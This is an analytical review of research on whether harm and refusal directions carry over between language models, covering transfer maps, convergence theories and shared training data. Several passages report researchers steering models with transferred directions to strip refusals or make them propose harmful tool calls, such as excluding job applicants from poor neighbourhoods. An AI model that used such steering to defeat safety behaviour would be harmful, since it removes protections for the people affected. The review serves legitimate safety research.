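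The evidence from the smallest models covers only harm, not refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan trained harm probes on five base Mamba models (state-space models, like Falcon-Mamba) with 130 million to 7 billion parameters. The probes used the step size, which a Mamba layer computes for each token to control how much that token changes the model's running summary of the text. AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 on the same kind of matched prompts as in their Falcon-Mamba test.

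Since these are base models, they must have learned the distinction in pretraining, and 130 million parameters were enough to learn it. The test is fairly easy, though, because the matched prompts name different actions. A model could do well by telling dangerous actions from harmless ones, without any broader concept of harm. Bosco and Srinivasan also trained a new probe for each model, so their results are not evidence of transfer between sizes.

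### The Linear Representation Transferability hypothesis

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, offer an explanation of why directions should carry over between sizes. Take a source model S and a target model T that share a tokenizer and learned from the same dataset. The hypothesis is that some layer of S and some layer of T are related by an affine map A, meaning a linear map plus an offset, so that for any text x of the kind found in the dataset

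$$h_T(x) \approx A(h_S(x))$$

Bello and colleagues deliberately leave open how close the approximation has to be.

Their argument is that models trained on the same text draw on the same large stock of features, and that each model compresses these features linearly into the dimensions it has. If z(x) lists the features active in a text, then

$$h_S = C_S\, z + b_S, \qquad h_T = C_T\, z + b_T$$

where the matrices C do the compressing. If z can be worked out from the source's activation, the target's activation follows by an affine map.

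A small model may combine features that a larger one stores separately, which makes its directions less precise in the larger model. Suppose the large model stores three numbers, for harm, topic and rudeness. The small model has room for only two, so it stores harm plus rudeness in the first and topic in the second. A change in harm alone appears in the small model as (1, 0). The best reconstruction in the large model splits that change evenly between harm and rudeness, giving (0.5, 0, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.71 with the large model's harm direction, (1, 0, 0). The transferred direction would still affect harm, but it would affect rudeness just as much. Transferring a direction from the large model to the small one doesn't cause this problem.

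To support the idea that models share a stock of features, Bello and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, each with 16,384 feature vectors. They used a linear map to predict the smaller model's vectors from the larger model's, and report a total error of about 114, far below the error for random matrices. This probably isn't the strong evidence they say it is. If each feature vector has length 1, as is usual for sparse autoencoders, the smaller model's vectors have a combined size of √16,384, or 128, so an error of 114 leaves 79% of their squared size unexplained. Because the map has 3,584 numbers per feature to predict from, it would leave only about 78% unexplained even if the two sets of vectors were unrelated. The random matrices may have produced larger errors only because their entries were larger.

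### Refusal and other behaviours in Gemma

The steering experiments test the hypothesis more directly. For refusal, Bello and colleagues fitted an affine map from the 2B chat model to the 9B one, using ten million tokens of either general text or general text mixed with chat. They did not select harmful prompts for the fitting, which avoids the main weakness of many maps between model families.

They then computed a difference in means in the small model from 128 AdvBench prompts and 128 Alpaca prompts, and mapped it into the large model. They steered the large model with this vector at a range of strengths while it answered AdvBench prompts, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, judged whether each reply was harmless. The mapped vector had about the same effect as the large model's own vector.

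Each point in this comparison averages only 15 replies. If half of them are harmless, the standard error is 13 percentage points, and a gap of up to about 36 points between the carried-over vector and the native one could be due to chance. The experiment can therefore show that the carried-over vector has a large effect, but not that its effect matches the native vector's.

The paper's formula for transferring a vector adds the map's offset, which should have cancelled out. If the experiments followed the formula, every transferred vector contained the same extra component, whatever its source. Testing random vectors sent through the same map would have shown how much of the effect came from that component, but the refusal test compares the transferred vector only with the target model's own vector.

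Bello and colleagues tried to transfer many behaviours besides refusal. Using features from the 2B model, they steered the 9B base model to write in capital letters, mention dogs or continue in French. They also used 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's attitudes, and compared the 9B model's answers under its own vector with its answers under the mapped one. The average correlation was 0.73 for preferring immediate rewards, 0.81 for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), 0.92 for both deontology and average utilitarianism, and 0.98 for believing that no human is watching.

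These correlations are less impressive than they look. Bello and colleagues computed them across questions at each steering strength, and a model favours some answers over others even without steering. Suppose its preferences on three questions are 2, 0 and −1. If neither vector has any effect, both sets of preferences remain 2, 0 and −1, and the correlation is 1. A better measure would correlate the changes the two vectors cause.

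If the results hold, the map transfers directions for dogs and French as well as for refusal. That would make it a general relation between the two models' activation spaces rather than something specific to harm.

### Unsafe tool calls

*PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) tested larger targets and a different behaviour. It used models that could call tools, such as a function for processing job applications, and measured how often they proposed a call that would advance a harmful request. A reply that proposed such a call counted as unsafe even if its text refused the request. The requests involved discrimination, invasion of privacy, deception and manipulation. In one example, Ministral 3 14B refused to exclude job candidates from poor neighbourhoods, but with a carried-over direction it proposed a call to exclude them.

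All the requests used to find the direction were harmful, so a simple contrast between harmful and harmless prompts was not available. Bonás and colleagues instead weighted each request's activation x by how much its rate of unsafe replies z differed from the average:

$$d \propto \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar{z})\,x_i$$

If every request had produced either only unsafe replies or no unsafe replies, this direction would point the same way as the difference in means between the two groups. It is closer to a refusal direction than to a harm direction, because it separates requests the model acts on from those it doesn't.

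Bonás and colleagues estimated the direction in the smaller model of each family and mapped it into a larger model from the same family. They built the map from about a thousand benign inputs, with no harmful prompts or safety labels. The table shows the share of unsafe replies before and after steering, from 40 test scenarios in five languages. When the researchers added the direction, they also told the model to refuse harmful requests. They left out this instruction when they subtracted the direction.

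| Source | Target | Direction added | Direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B | 0% → 76.0% | not tested |
| Ministral 3 8B | Ministral 3 14B | 0.8% → 4.4% | 18.6% → 10.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 4.4% → 31.9% | 48.4% → 13.0% |

Random directions of the same strength changed these rates by at most 1.6 points, and accuracy on ordinary tool tasks fell by at most 2.2 points. The transferred direction therefore has a causal effect that is not just the result of damage to the model.

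The Qwen map could preserve only 24% of the direction's squared length, compared with 42% for Llama and 59% for Ministral. After rescaling, what remained of the Qwen direction still had the largest effect of the three, so steering evidently doesn't require the close match between activation spaces that the transferability hypothesis describes.

The smaller model's direction sometimes worked better than the larger model's own and sometimes worse. Adding the larger model's own direction raised unsafe replies by 0.9 points in Qwen, 7.4 in Ministral and 76.8 in Llama. The larger Qwen model proposed hardly any unsafe calls without steering, which probably left too few examples to estimate its direction well. Bonás and colleagues chose the strength of each direction separately, so these figures don't measure the quality of the directions alone.

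One control casts doubt on the Llama result. Bonás and colleagues shuffled the labels among groups of requests in the 70B model and computed a direction from the shuffled data. Adding it raised unsafe replies by 46.5 points, compared with 27.5 for the direction carried over from the 8B model. They shuffled only once, so the larger increase could be due to chance. Still, the increase alone is poor evidence that the 8B model's information about unsafe calls reached the 70B model. The reduction is better evidence, because subtracting the carried-over direction lowered unsafe replies by 35.2 points, compared with 17.6 for the shuffled one.

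The carried-over direction may also partly control how readily a model calls tools. In Ministral, a direction for making any tool call had a larger effect than the carried-over one, whether added or subtracted. In Qwen, the any-call direction had a much smaller effect, 19 points compared with 76. The any-call direction came from the same harmful requests, on which many calls are unsafe, so the comparison can't cleanly separate a general tendency to call tools from a tendency to make unsafe calls.

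The size of the effect also depends on the judge. A DeepSeek model produced the main labels. Claude and Grok judged 952 replies from the 70B model that contained possible unsafe calls, and disagreed on 59% of them. Across the three judges, estimates of the reduction ranged from 12 to 39 points, and estimates of the increase from 11 to 30. Both changes had the same direction under all three judges, but no human checked the labels.

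### The largest models and reasoning models

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) used a much larger target, transferring a direction from Qwen3 1.7B to Qwen3 models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters. The two largest use only some of their parameters for each token. All are reasoning models, and the direction controls how often they check their own work, for example by starting a paragraph of reasoning with "Wait".

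On 400 mathematics questions, the carried-over direction removed 88% to 92% of the detected self-checks in the larger models and shortened their output by 30% to 35%. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Random directions passed through the same maps made the output slightly longer, so the maps alone can't explain the effect. On competition problems, accuracy in the larger models fell by 3.2 to 5.6 points, perhaps because some of the removed checks were useful.

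Bello and colleagues had asked whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion, which is 700 times as large. Vitenko's largest target has 138 times as many parameters as the source, so the result makes a 700-fold transfer more plausible but doesn't show that it would work. Vitenko's test was also easier than it could have been, because the models share a tokenizer and Vitenko tuned the strength of the direction separately for each target.

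Refusal may not transfer equally well at this size. *Beyond a Single Direction* reports that written reasoning partly rebuilds a refusal signal that steering has weakened, so a direction taken from a smaller model could match the larger model's own exactly and still control refusal poorly. Joad and colleagues do not claim that the refusal directions they found in smaller models have the same structure in models of 70 billion parameters or more.

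Outside researchers can't run these tests on closed frontier models, because commercial interfaces normally return only text, not activations. The developers have the necessary access, but all the evidence described here comes from models with public weights.

### Why siblings are weak evidence of convergence

Models in one family often share post-training examples as well as a tokenizer and training text. The transferability hypothesis requires the same data and tokenizer. Confirming it would show that models trained on the same text represent that text in linearly related ways, but not whether models trained on different text do too.

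Shared post-training may also make models in the same family refuse in similar ways. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared features of refusals, such as whether they include an apology or suggest an alternative. The rates of these features differed by an average of only 2.4 percentage points between Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Between Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, the average difference was 8.7 points, and apologies rose from 14% of refusals to 61%. Models in some families may therefore share less of their post-training than models in others.

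Developers sometimes also train a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one in the same family, which is called distillation. The smaller model might then learn a distinction between harmful and harmless requests that it would not have learned otherwise.

Successful transfer between sibling models is therefore weak evidence of independent convergence. Suppose transfer would succeed 95% of the time if most learners arrive at the same concept of harm, and 90% of the time if they don't but the siblings share data and training. A success would then multiply the odds in favour of convergence by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. A failure would be more informative, because it would halve the odds.

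Models from the same family are better suited to isolating the effect of size, because they have much else in common. To study convergence, researchers could transfer a direction from an 8-billion-parameter model to both a 70-billion-parameter model in the same family and a similarly large model from another developer, using maps fitted on the same benign text. If the direction worked equally well in both, a shared tokenizer and shared post-training would be less likely to explain the transfer, although the two developers might still have used much of the same pretraining text.

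## Do theories of convergent representation and natural abstraction predict this transfer?

Two general hypotheses predict at least some transfer of harm directions between models. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many different learners arrive at the same summaries of the world because of how the world is structured. Both hypotheses predict transfer for mathematics and sentiment as much as for harm, so the transfer of harm directions reveals little about values in particular.

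### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks with different training data, tasks and even kinds of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects; the shadows correspond to training data. A photograph of a dog and its caption come from the same event, so a vision model and a language model could each recover something about that event from its own data.

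Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. The first is the number of tasks, since fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few. A language model that predicts recipes, proofs and court reports faces more constraints than one that only sorts film reviews. The second is capacity, since a larger model is more likely to come close to the best representation, if one exists. The third is a bias towards simplicity. A large network could fit the same data in many ways, but training tends to find simple ones, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency grows with model size.

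*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) proves that embedded deep linear networks, a simplified kind of network, can converge perfectly to shared representations. Most of the lowest-error solutions in these networks don't have shared representations, so something about training has to favour those that do. This supports the idea that fitting the data is not enough by itself to produce convergence.

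Huh and colleagues also work out what full convergence would look like in an idealised world. They consider models that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together. The best such model gives observations a and b representations with the dot product

$$f(a) \cdot f(b) = \log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together and c is a constant. If they occur together eight times as often as chance would suggest, the logarithm is about 2.1. If they occur together only as often as chance, it is 0. These frequencies depend on the events and not on the medium, so a model of images and a model of text would end up with the same dot products. Two sets of vectors with the same dot products differ only by a rotation or a reflection. In this idealised world, a single rotation would therefore align the two models' entire spaces.

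The argument assumes that every observation preserves all the information about an event, but Huh and colleagues accept that real observations don't. Their example is the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a photograph. Fraud is also hard to show, because a picture of a forged contract may look just like a picture of a genuine one. Huh and colleagues suggest that two models converge only as far as their inputs contain the same information. This limit should matter less for two language models, because both learn from text.

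### Counting shared neighbours

To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues compare which inputs lie close together in each model. For each of n inputs, they find the k nearest other inputs in model A, do the same in model B, and count how many appear in both lists. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share:

$$m = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Suppose that two toy models each place five prompts along a line, and that k is 2.

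| Prompt | Position in A | Position in B | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bomb | 0 | 0 | poisoning, feeding | poisoning, feeding | 2 |
| Poisoning a dog | 1 | 6 | bomb, feeding | feeding, bomb | 2 |
| Feeding a dog | 5 | 8 | bread, poisoning | poisoning, bomb | 1 |
| Baking bread | 7 | 20 | feeding, fractions | fractions, feeding | 2 |
| Adding fractions | 10 | 21 | bread, feeding | bread, feeding | 2 |

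The models share nine of the ten neighbours, so the score is 0.9. But poisoning a dog is closest to making a bomb in A and to feeding a dog in B, a difference that could matter for safety. The score does not reflect this because it depends only on which prompts are among the nearest two, not on how near they are.

A score of 0.9 is also less impressive than it looks. Each list contains two of only four other prompts, so two random lists would share half their entries on average. Of the 120 ways to match A's five prompts with B's, eight give a score of 0.9, so a score this high would occur by chance about one time in 15.

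Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to one another. They then compared language models with vision models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16, which means the models shared fewer than two of every ten nearest neighbours on average. With about a thousand image-caption pairs and ten neighbours each, chance is only about 0.01 for a single pair of layers, so the similarity is real. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

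### Local and global agreement

Larger models can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. One of the two reasons that Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* is width, the number of dimensions in each activation. Width particularly affects global measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the dot products between all pairs of inputs at once. For 1,024 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, the simplest version of CKA would be about 0.8 out of 1 even if both models produced only independent random noise.

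The other reason is that deeper models have more chances of a high score, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model many times and repeat the whole comparison each time, including the search for the best layers. They take the 95th percentile of the resulting scores as a threshold τ, and rescale the real score s:

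$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

For the two toy models, τ is 0.9, so the calibrated score is zero. Five prompts are too few to show that the models are similar.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. Calibration lowered the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for Procrustes distance, which measures how much mismatch remains after the best rotation, fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed at about 0.85. As capability rose, the models' representations became more similar in which inputs were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhoods.

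*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) disputes the idea that only local structure converges. Nearest-neighbour scores differ from CKA in two ways, because they are local rather than global and they ignore distances, so comparing them with CKA can't show which difference matters. The paper introduces a global measure that also ignores distances. For each of two models, it connects all the inputs into one tree with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that the two trees share. The toy models score 1.0 on this measure because both trees link the prompts in the order they appear in the table.

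By this measure, language and vision models became more similar as they became more capable, even after calibration. Agreement weakened at both the local and global scales when You and colleagues also required the linked inputs to be similar distances apart.

For the transfer of directions, the disagreement about distances matters more than the dispute about scale. A rotation can't fit two models exactly if their distances differ, but a general linear map might. However, neither study compared two language models, and Llama probably has more in common with Mistral than with an image model.

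### Translation without paired texts

Learning an alignment map between two models usually requires shared texts, which both models have processed. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, learned one without them. They studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They conjecture that models with the same training objective and the same kind of input converge closely enough to learn a map between them without shared texts.

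The vec2vec method starts with a million vectors from each of two models, computed from different sets of texts. A translator network converts vectors from one model's space to the other's, while a second network is trained to distinguish the translated vectors from real ones. The translator is trained to make them indistinguishable, to keep each vector close to the original when it is translated to the other space and back, and to preserve the relations between texts.

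Jha and colleagues then checked whether each translated vector was closer to the correct target than to any of 8,191 alternatives. Across 20 ordered pairs of models, this was true for 82% to 100% of texts. Six pairs are weak evidence because both models are built on BERT and their vectors already matched at least 99% of the time without translation. The other 14 pairs had almost no matches before translation and also reached high accuracy after it.

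Cosine similarity can be misleading. Vectors translated between two of the models, Granite and GTE, had an average cosine of 0.87 with their targets and identified the correct text 95% of the time. A simpler matching method had a cosine of 0.85 but almost never identified the correct text.

The translators were trained on questions and Wikipedia passages, and some worked poorly on other material. Between the models GTR and E5, accuracy fell from 84% on text like the training data to 53% on tweets and 1% on medical records. So the structure these two models share may be less universal than the paper's title suggests, or the translator may have learned only part of it.

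Vec2vec would be useful for studying harm directions because it does not use information about which texts correspond, so it could not line up harmful and harmless prompts by design, as a map fitted on those prompts can. If researchers trained it between two chat models on ordinary text and it mapped one model's harm direction onto the other's, that would be strong evidence of shared structure. Its success with embedding models is only indirect evidence, because those models are explicitly trained to represent meaning and do not refuse requests.

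### Natural abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, is about concepts, not whole activation spaces. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post critical of the hypothesis, describes natural abstractions as fairly low-dimensional summaries that contain information relevant for prediction. A wide variety of cognitive systems should, under the hypothesis, converge on them. For example, a gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature alone is enough for many predictions about it.

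In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell state a mathematical version. Two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Wentworth and Lorell show that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, only if hers meets two conditions.

The first is mediation, which means that the latent Λ explains everything the two parts have in common:

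$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

If someone rolls a die of unknown bias in two batches, the first batch helps predict the second only because it gives information about the bias. Anyone who already knew the bias would learn nothing about the second batch from the first.

The second condition is redundancy: either part is enough to work out the latent. In the approximate version, the uncertainty that remains after seeing one part, measured in bits, is at most some small ε:

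$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \varepsilon, \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \varepsilon$$

The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant in this sense, since almost any small patch of the frame reveals it.

A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. For example, the temperature of a gas in equilibrium is a natural latent if the two parts are well-separated regions of the gas. Either region is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the exact state of one region gives almost no further information about the other.

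These conditions guarantee translation. A redundant latent is information that both parts contain. Bob's latent explains everything the two parts share, so it must contain that information too. Alice's latent only has to be redundant for this to work, which makes the argument useful for thinking about harm.

Let X₁ be a request on an internet forum and X₂ the replies. Harmfulness doesn't mediate between them, because a request and its replies also share a topic. But it could be redundant, if a reader could tell from either one alone that the request was harmful. In that case, any model that fully explained how requests and replies go together would have to contain information about harm.

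The theorem's guarantee of a shared representation is much weaker for borderline cases of harm than for plain ones. If mediation holds exactly, Bob's latent leaves at most 2ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's. When each part is enough to tell with 99% certainty whether a request is harmful, ε is about 0.08 and the limit is 0.16 bits. At 95% certainty, the limit rises to 0.57 bits, and a yes-or-no question has at most one bit of uncertainty.

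The theorem also guarantees only that some function maps Bob's latent to Alice's. That function could be very complicated, so the theorem doesn't predict a linear direction. Real language models don't meet its assumptions either, since they don't make identical predictions or explain everything that two pieces of text have in common.

### Criticism of the theory, and the case of human values

In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed Wentworth's work from before this version of the theory. They separated the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from his mathematical account of those abstractions as redundant information. They thought several key claims lacked theoretical support and questioned the work's research methods and relevance to alignment. They were more sympathetic to asking whether different systems converge than to trying to answer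 it mainly with theory.

Wentworth largely accepted the criticism about missing support. He had assumed from intuitions about physics that distant parts of a system usually share only low-dimensional information, and he conceded that this may not be true in general. If it isn't, some natural latents could be far too complicated to correspond to an ordinary concept. The 2025 theorems address part of the criticism by establishing when translation is possible, but they don't show which human concepts qualify.

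Wentworth doesn't treat all human concepts as natural. His 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, covered unnatural abstractions in humans. He and Lorell also point out that a natural latent does not always exist for a given set of observations. Human values may therefore not be natural abstractions. Whether an act is harmful can depend on consent, intention and local rules, and two observers who see different parts of a situation may judge it differently.

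However, people's judgements about harm also affect the world, because people pass laws against what they consider harmful, condemn it and refuse to help with it. Someone who knows what people consider harmful can therefore predict a great deal about what they will do and write. This would make "what people consider harmful" a natural abstraction even if harm itself were not one. A model could learn what people consider harmful very well and still share all the mistakes in their judgements.

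### What the hypotheses predict for harm directions

If the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is true and training text contains enough information about harm, maps fitted on ordinary text should transfer harm directions between models, and more accurately as both models become more capable. Refusal depends on a developer's policy as well as on the outside world, so the hypothesis predicts transfer of refusal directions only to the extent that they depend on a representation of harm.

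The first prediction has some support, since Sudakov and colleagues used maps fitted on general conversations to transfer refusal directions between models. The second remains largely untested. Kim and Han come closest to testing it. They visually compared directions from eleven models of different sizes and found that directions for the same concept clustered together, but this doesn't show whether agreement improves with capability. If harm directions matched less well between stronger models than between weaker ones, even with large test sets and calibrated scores, that would count against the hypothesis.

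The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that if harm is a natural abstraction, any model that predicts text well enough should contain information about it, whatever its architecture. The evidence from Falcon-Mamba and other models without attention is therefore encouraging. A failed linear map would not refute this prediction, because the theorem also allows non-linear maps. It would be stronger evidence against the prediction if two models predicted text about equally well, but even a flexible, non-linear map could not recover one model's judgements of harm from the other's activations.

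Even if two models' representations match, the match wouldn't show what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If something in an animal's brain responds to horses, and also to cows on dark nights, it might represent horses and sometimes make mistakes, or it might represent "horses or cows in the dark". Similarly, a direction that responds to bomb-making and to innocent uses of "kill" might represent harm imperfectly, or it might represent "harmful or alarming". Similarity measures can't distinguish these possibilities, because two models could share either representation.

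The choice of test prompts adds to this uncertainty. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that no consensus exists on what representations are converging to, and argues that models and their capacity alone are unlikely to explain alignment, because representations also depend on the inputs. A close match on one set of harmful prompts may therefore partly reflect how the prompts were chosen.

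### Why general alignment carries every direction

If a map aligns the whole of two activation spaces, it must also carry the harm direction. Suppose that one rotation R and one offset b relate the activations of two models on every text x:

$$h_B(x) = R\,h_A(x) + b$$

Now compute a difference in means in model B, using any two sets of prompts H and S:

$$r_B = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} \left(R\,h_A(p) + b\right) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{q \in S} \left(R\,h_A(q) + b\right) = R\,r_A$$

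The offset cancels, so B's direction is exactly A's direction rotated. This result doesn't depend on H being harmful. It would be the same if H contained prompts about dogs and S prompts about cats, or if a researcher had sorted the prompts by coin toss, provided that both models received the same two sets. Probes also transfer, with every prompt's score shifting by the same constant.

When two models' representation spaces are aligned in this way, the models share a representation of harm as part of that general alignment, so we should already expect a harm direction to transfer between them. The transfer doesn't show that harm is a more natural concept than any other, or that values are especially easy for models to learn.

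Other directions also transfer, as the argument predicts. In Kim and Han's experiment with anchor prompts, the average AUROC in the four better-matched families was 1.00 for mathematics and toxicity, 0.95 for refusal (seventh of the ten concepts) and 0.88 for sentiment. Steering with transferred directions also shifted sentiment and emotion as intended. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, had an AUROC of 1.00 and transferred better than harm, so good transfer does not show that a concept is a natural part of good values.

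This ranking is only rough evidence because some tests were easier than others and several scores were near the maximum. Kim and Han used anchor prompts instead of a rotation, so their results show that many concepts transfer, but not that a single rotation aligns the spaces.

Real alignment is imperfect, which makes the transfer of harm somewhat more informative. Let e(x) be the error that the map makes on text x. The difference between B's own direction and the mapped one is then

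$$r_B - R\,r_A = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} e(p) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{q \in S} e(q)$$

The direction transfers well if the average error is about the same on harmful and harmless prompts, even when the errors on individual prompts are large. But a map can fit well overall and still lose the harm direction. Suppose the map explains 90% of the variation in B's activations, and the difference between harmful and harmless prompts accounts for 2%. That 2% could lie entirely within the 10% that the map fails to explain, but successful transfer rules this out.

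This possibility is realistic, since the maps in *PRISM* lost much of the direction that the researchers were transferring. When maps fit that loosely overall, we can't assume they will preserve any particular concept.

Alignment at one layer also does not determine behaviour. It ensures that the second model contains the same information about harm, but the model's later layers may not use it to refuse, as the results for Codestral-Mamba suggest. When a transferred direction does change refusals, the two models must act on that information in partly similar ways. Similar post-training is a likely reason, since most developers train their chat models to refuse many of the same requests.

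### What would single out harm

To show that harm transfers unusually well, researchers would have to compare it with other concepts under the same map. They could fit the map on ordinary text, then transfer directions for harm and for 50 concepts unrelated to values. For each concept, they would calculate the share of the possible improvement that transfer achieves, using the earlier correction for scores near a ceiling. If the other concepts averaged 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10, a score of 0.72 for harm would be ordinary, while 0.95 would be well above what general alignment predicts.

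Each comparison concept would need to account for about as much variation in activations as harm does, because fitted maps tend to reproduce large differences between activations better than small ones. The target model's own directions would also need to detect each concept about as well as they detect harm. Otherwise, harm might appear to transfer better only because harmful prompts look very different from harmless ones.

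Kim and Han's results for Gemma show that the choice of test can make harm seem special. In one test, a probe trained on the other four families assigned each of Gemma's prompts to one of the ten concepts. It correctly classified 87% of the refusal prompts, 56% of the science prompts and at most 7% of those for any other concept. This may not mean that refusal transfers unusually well, because a probe that assigned most of Gemma's prompts to refusal, whatever they were about, would produce the same pattern. In the separate yes-or-no tests, where this can't happen, refusal had an AUROC of 0.80 in Gemma, lower than mathematics, toxicity and factual questions.

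If harm did transfer unusually well in a matched comparison, safety training would be the first explanation to check. Every chat model receives a lot of it, which could make harm more prominent and more uniform than other concepts. Researchers could test this by repeating the comparison in base models. If the advantage disappeared there, it would come from assistant training, but if it remained, models would be converging on harm more closely than on comparable concepts even before refusal training.

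If a map between models transferred most of the matched concepts but repeatedly failed to transfer harm, that would be good evidence against harm being a natural abstraction that language models share. The general claim of convergence would remain largely intact, because the models would still represent most of the other concepts similarly.

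## Could shared training data explain the transfer?

Shared training data could explain much of the transfer between models, but probably not all of it. Even models trained on separate texts in different languages represent sentences in similar ways, and a rotation can carry facts from one such model to another. However, nobody appears to have tried this with harm or refusal directions.

Models may share training data because their pretraining text overlaps, their developers use the same safety examples in post-training, or one model is trained on text that another generated.

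### Overlapping web text

Most large pretraining corpora draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that each developer filters and cleans differently. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that half of the unique documents in RedPajama, a public corpus, came from C4, an older filtered version of Common Crawl.

The overlap between two corpora can be a large share of one and a small share of the other. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a language model for Tamil, reports that 58% of C4's Tamil text also appears in CulturaX, a larger web corpus, but only 7% of CulturaX's Tamil text appears in C4. A model trained on C4's Tamil text would therefore share most of its training data with a model trained on CulturaX's, but the shared text would be only a small part of the second model's data.

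Some corpora share far less text. In Arabic, C4 and CulturaX share 9.16 billion tokens, while ArabicWeb24 and CulturaX share only 0.41 billion, according to *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025). Researchers could therefore reduce the text their models have in common, though not eliminate it, by choosing corpora carefully.

Counts of matching documents can also miss overlap. *What's In My Big Data?* found that documents from C4 made up only 0.04% of mC4-en, a corpus about ten times as large, even though the crawl data behind mC4-en included everything used for C4. This is probably because the two projects formatted the same pages differently.

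The developers of the best-known models don't publish their full corpora, but *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) notes that Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo all draw on overlapping web text, and describes complete independence as unattainable at that scale. Researchers who call such models "independently trained" usually mean that different teams built them in different ways, not that the training texts were different.

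Overlap in training data doesn't guarantee that directions will match closely, either. Gemma was probably trained on many of the same pages as the other families, yet its directions matched theirs poorly in Kim and Han's anchor test.

### Shared safety examples and borrowed text

Developers can also take safety examples from the same public datasets. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took base models from 25 data recipes, each a particular selection and filtering of pretraining text. They gave the models the same safety training, based partly on the public datasets WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, then compared how often each model refused each prompt in the same set of harmful requests. Refusal patterns correlated at 0.81 between models with the same recipe but different random seeds, and at 0.78 between models with different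 recipes.

Sharing a recipe therefore added little to the similarity. But the recipes may overlap, and all the models had the same architecture and safety examples, so shared data could still account for much of the 0.78. Some requests are also easier to refuse than others, which would raise the correlation between any two models.

Models trained on the same safety examples can compute refusal differently if the training method differs. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three post-training methods in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. All three models computed refusal in a distinct way when trained on written reasoning that justified each safety decision. Similar refusal directions in two companies' models could therefore come from similar training methods as well as similar data.

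Some developers train models on text that other models wrote. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1 8B to write about 100 billion tokens of pretraining text for a new model. The new model could have picked up Llama's judgements about harm from this text without being trained on the same data as Llama.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied 20 models and found that those with similar representations of benign prompts tended to share safety failures. Training one model on another's benign outputs increased both the similarity and the shared failures. Shared data can therefore make models more similar, but the result doesn't show that it accounts for all of the similarity between models.

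### Refusals in base models

Base models already refuse some requests before post-training, so overlapping web text could explain the transfer of refusal directions as well as harm directions. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on LessWrong, tested the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B on 100 harmful instructions. On average they refused 48%, compared with 90% for the matching chat models. The base models refused only 3% of harmless instructions, so a general tendency to decline doesn't explain the result.

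In the Qwen and Gemma base models, adding the chat model's refusal direction increased refusals, and ablating it removed nearly all of them. Post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that these models had already learned.

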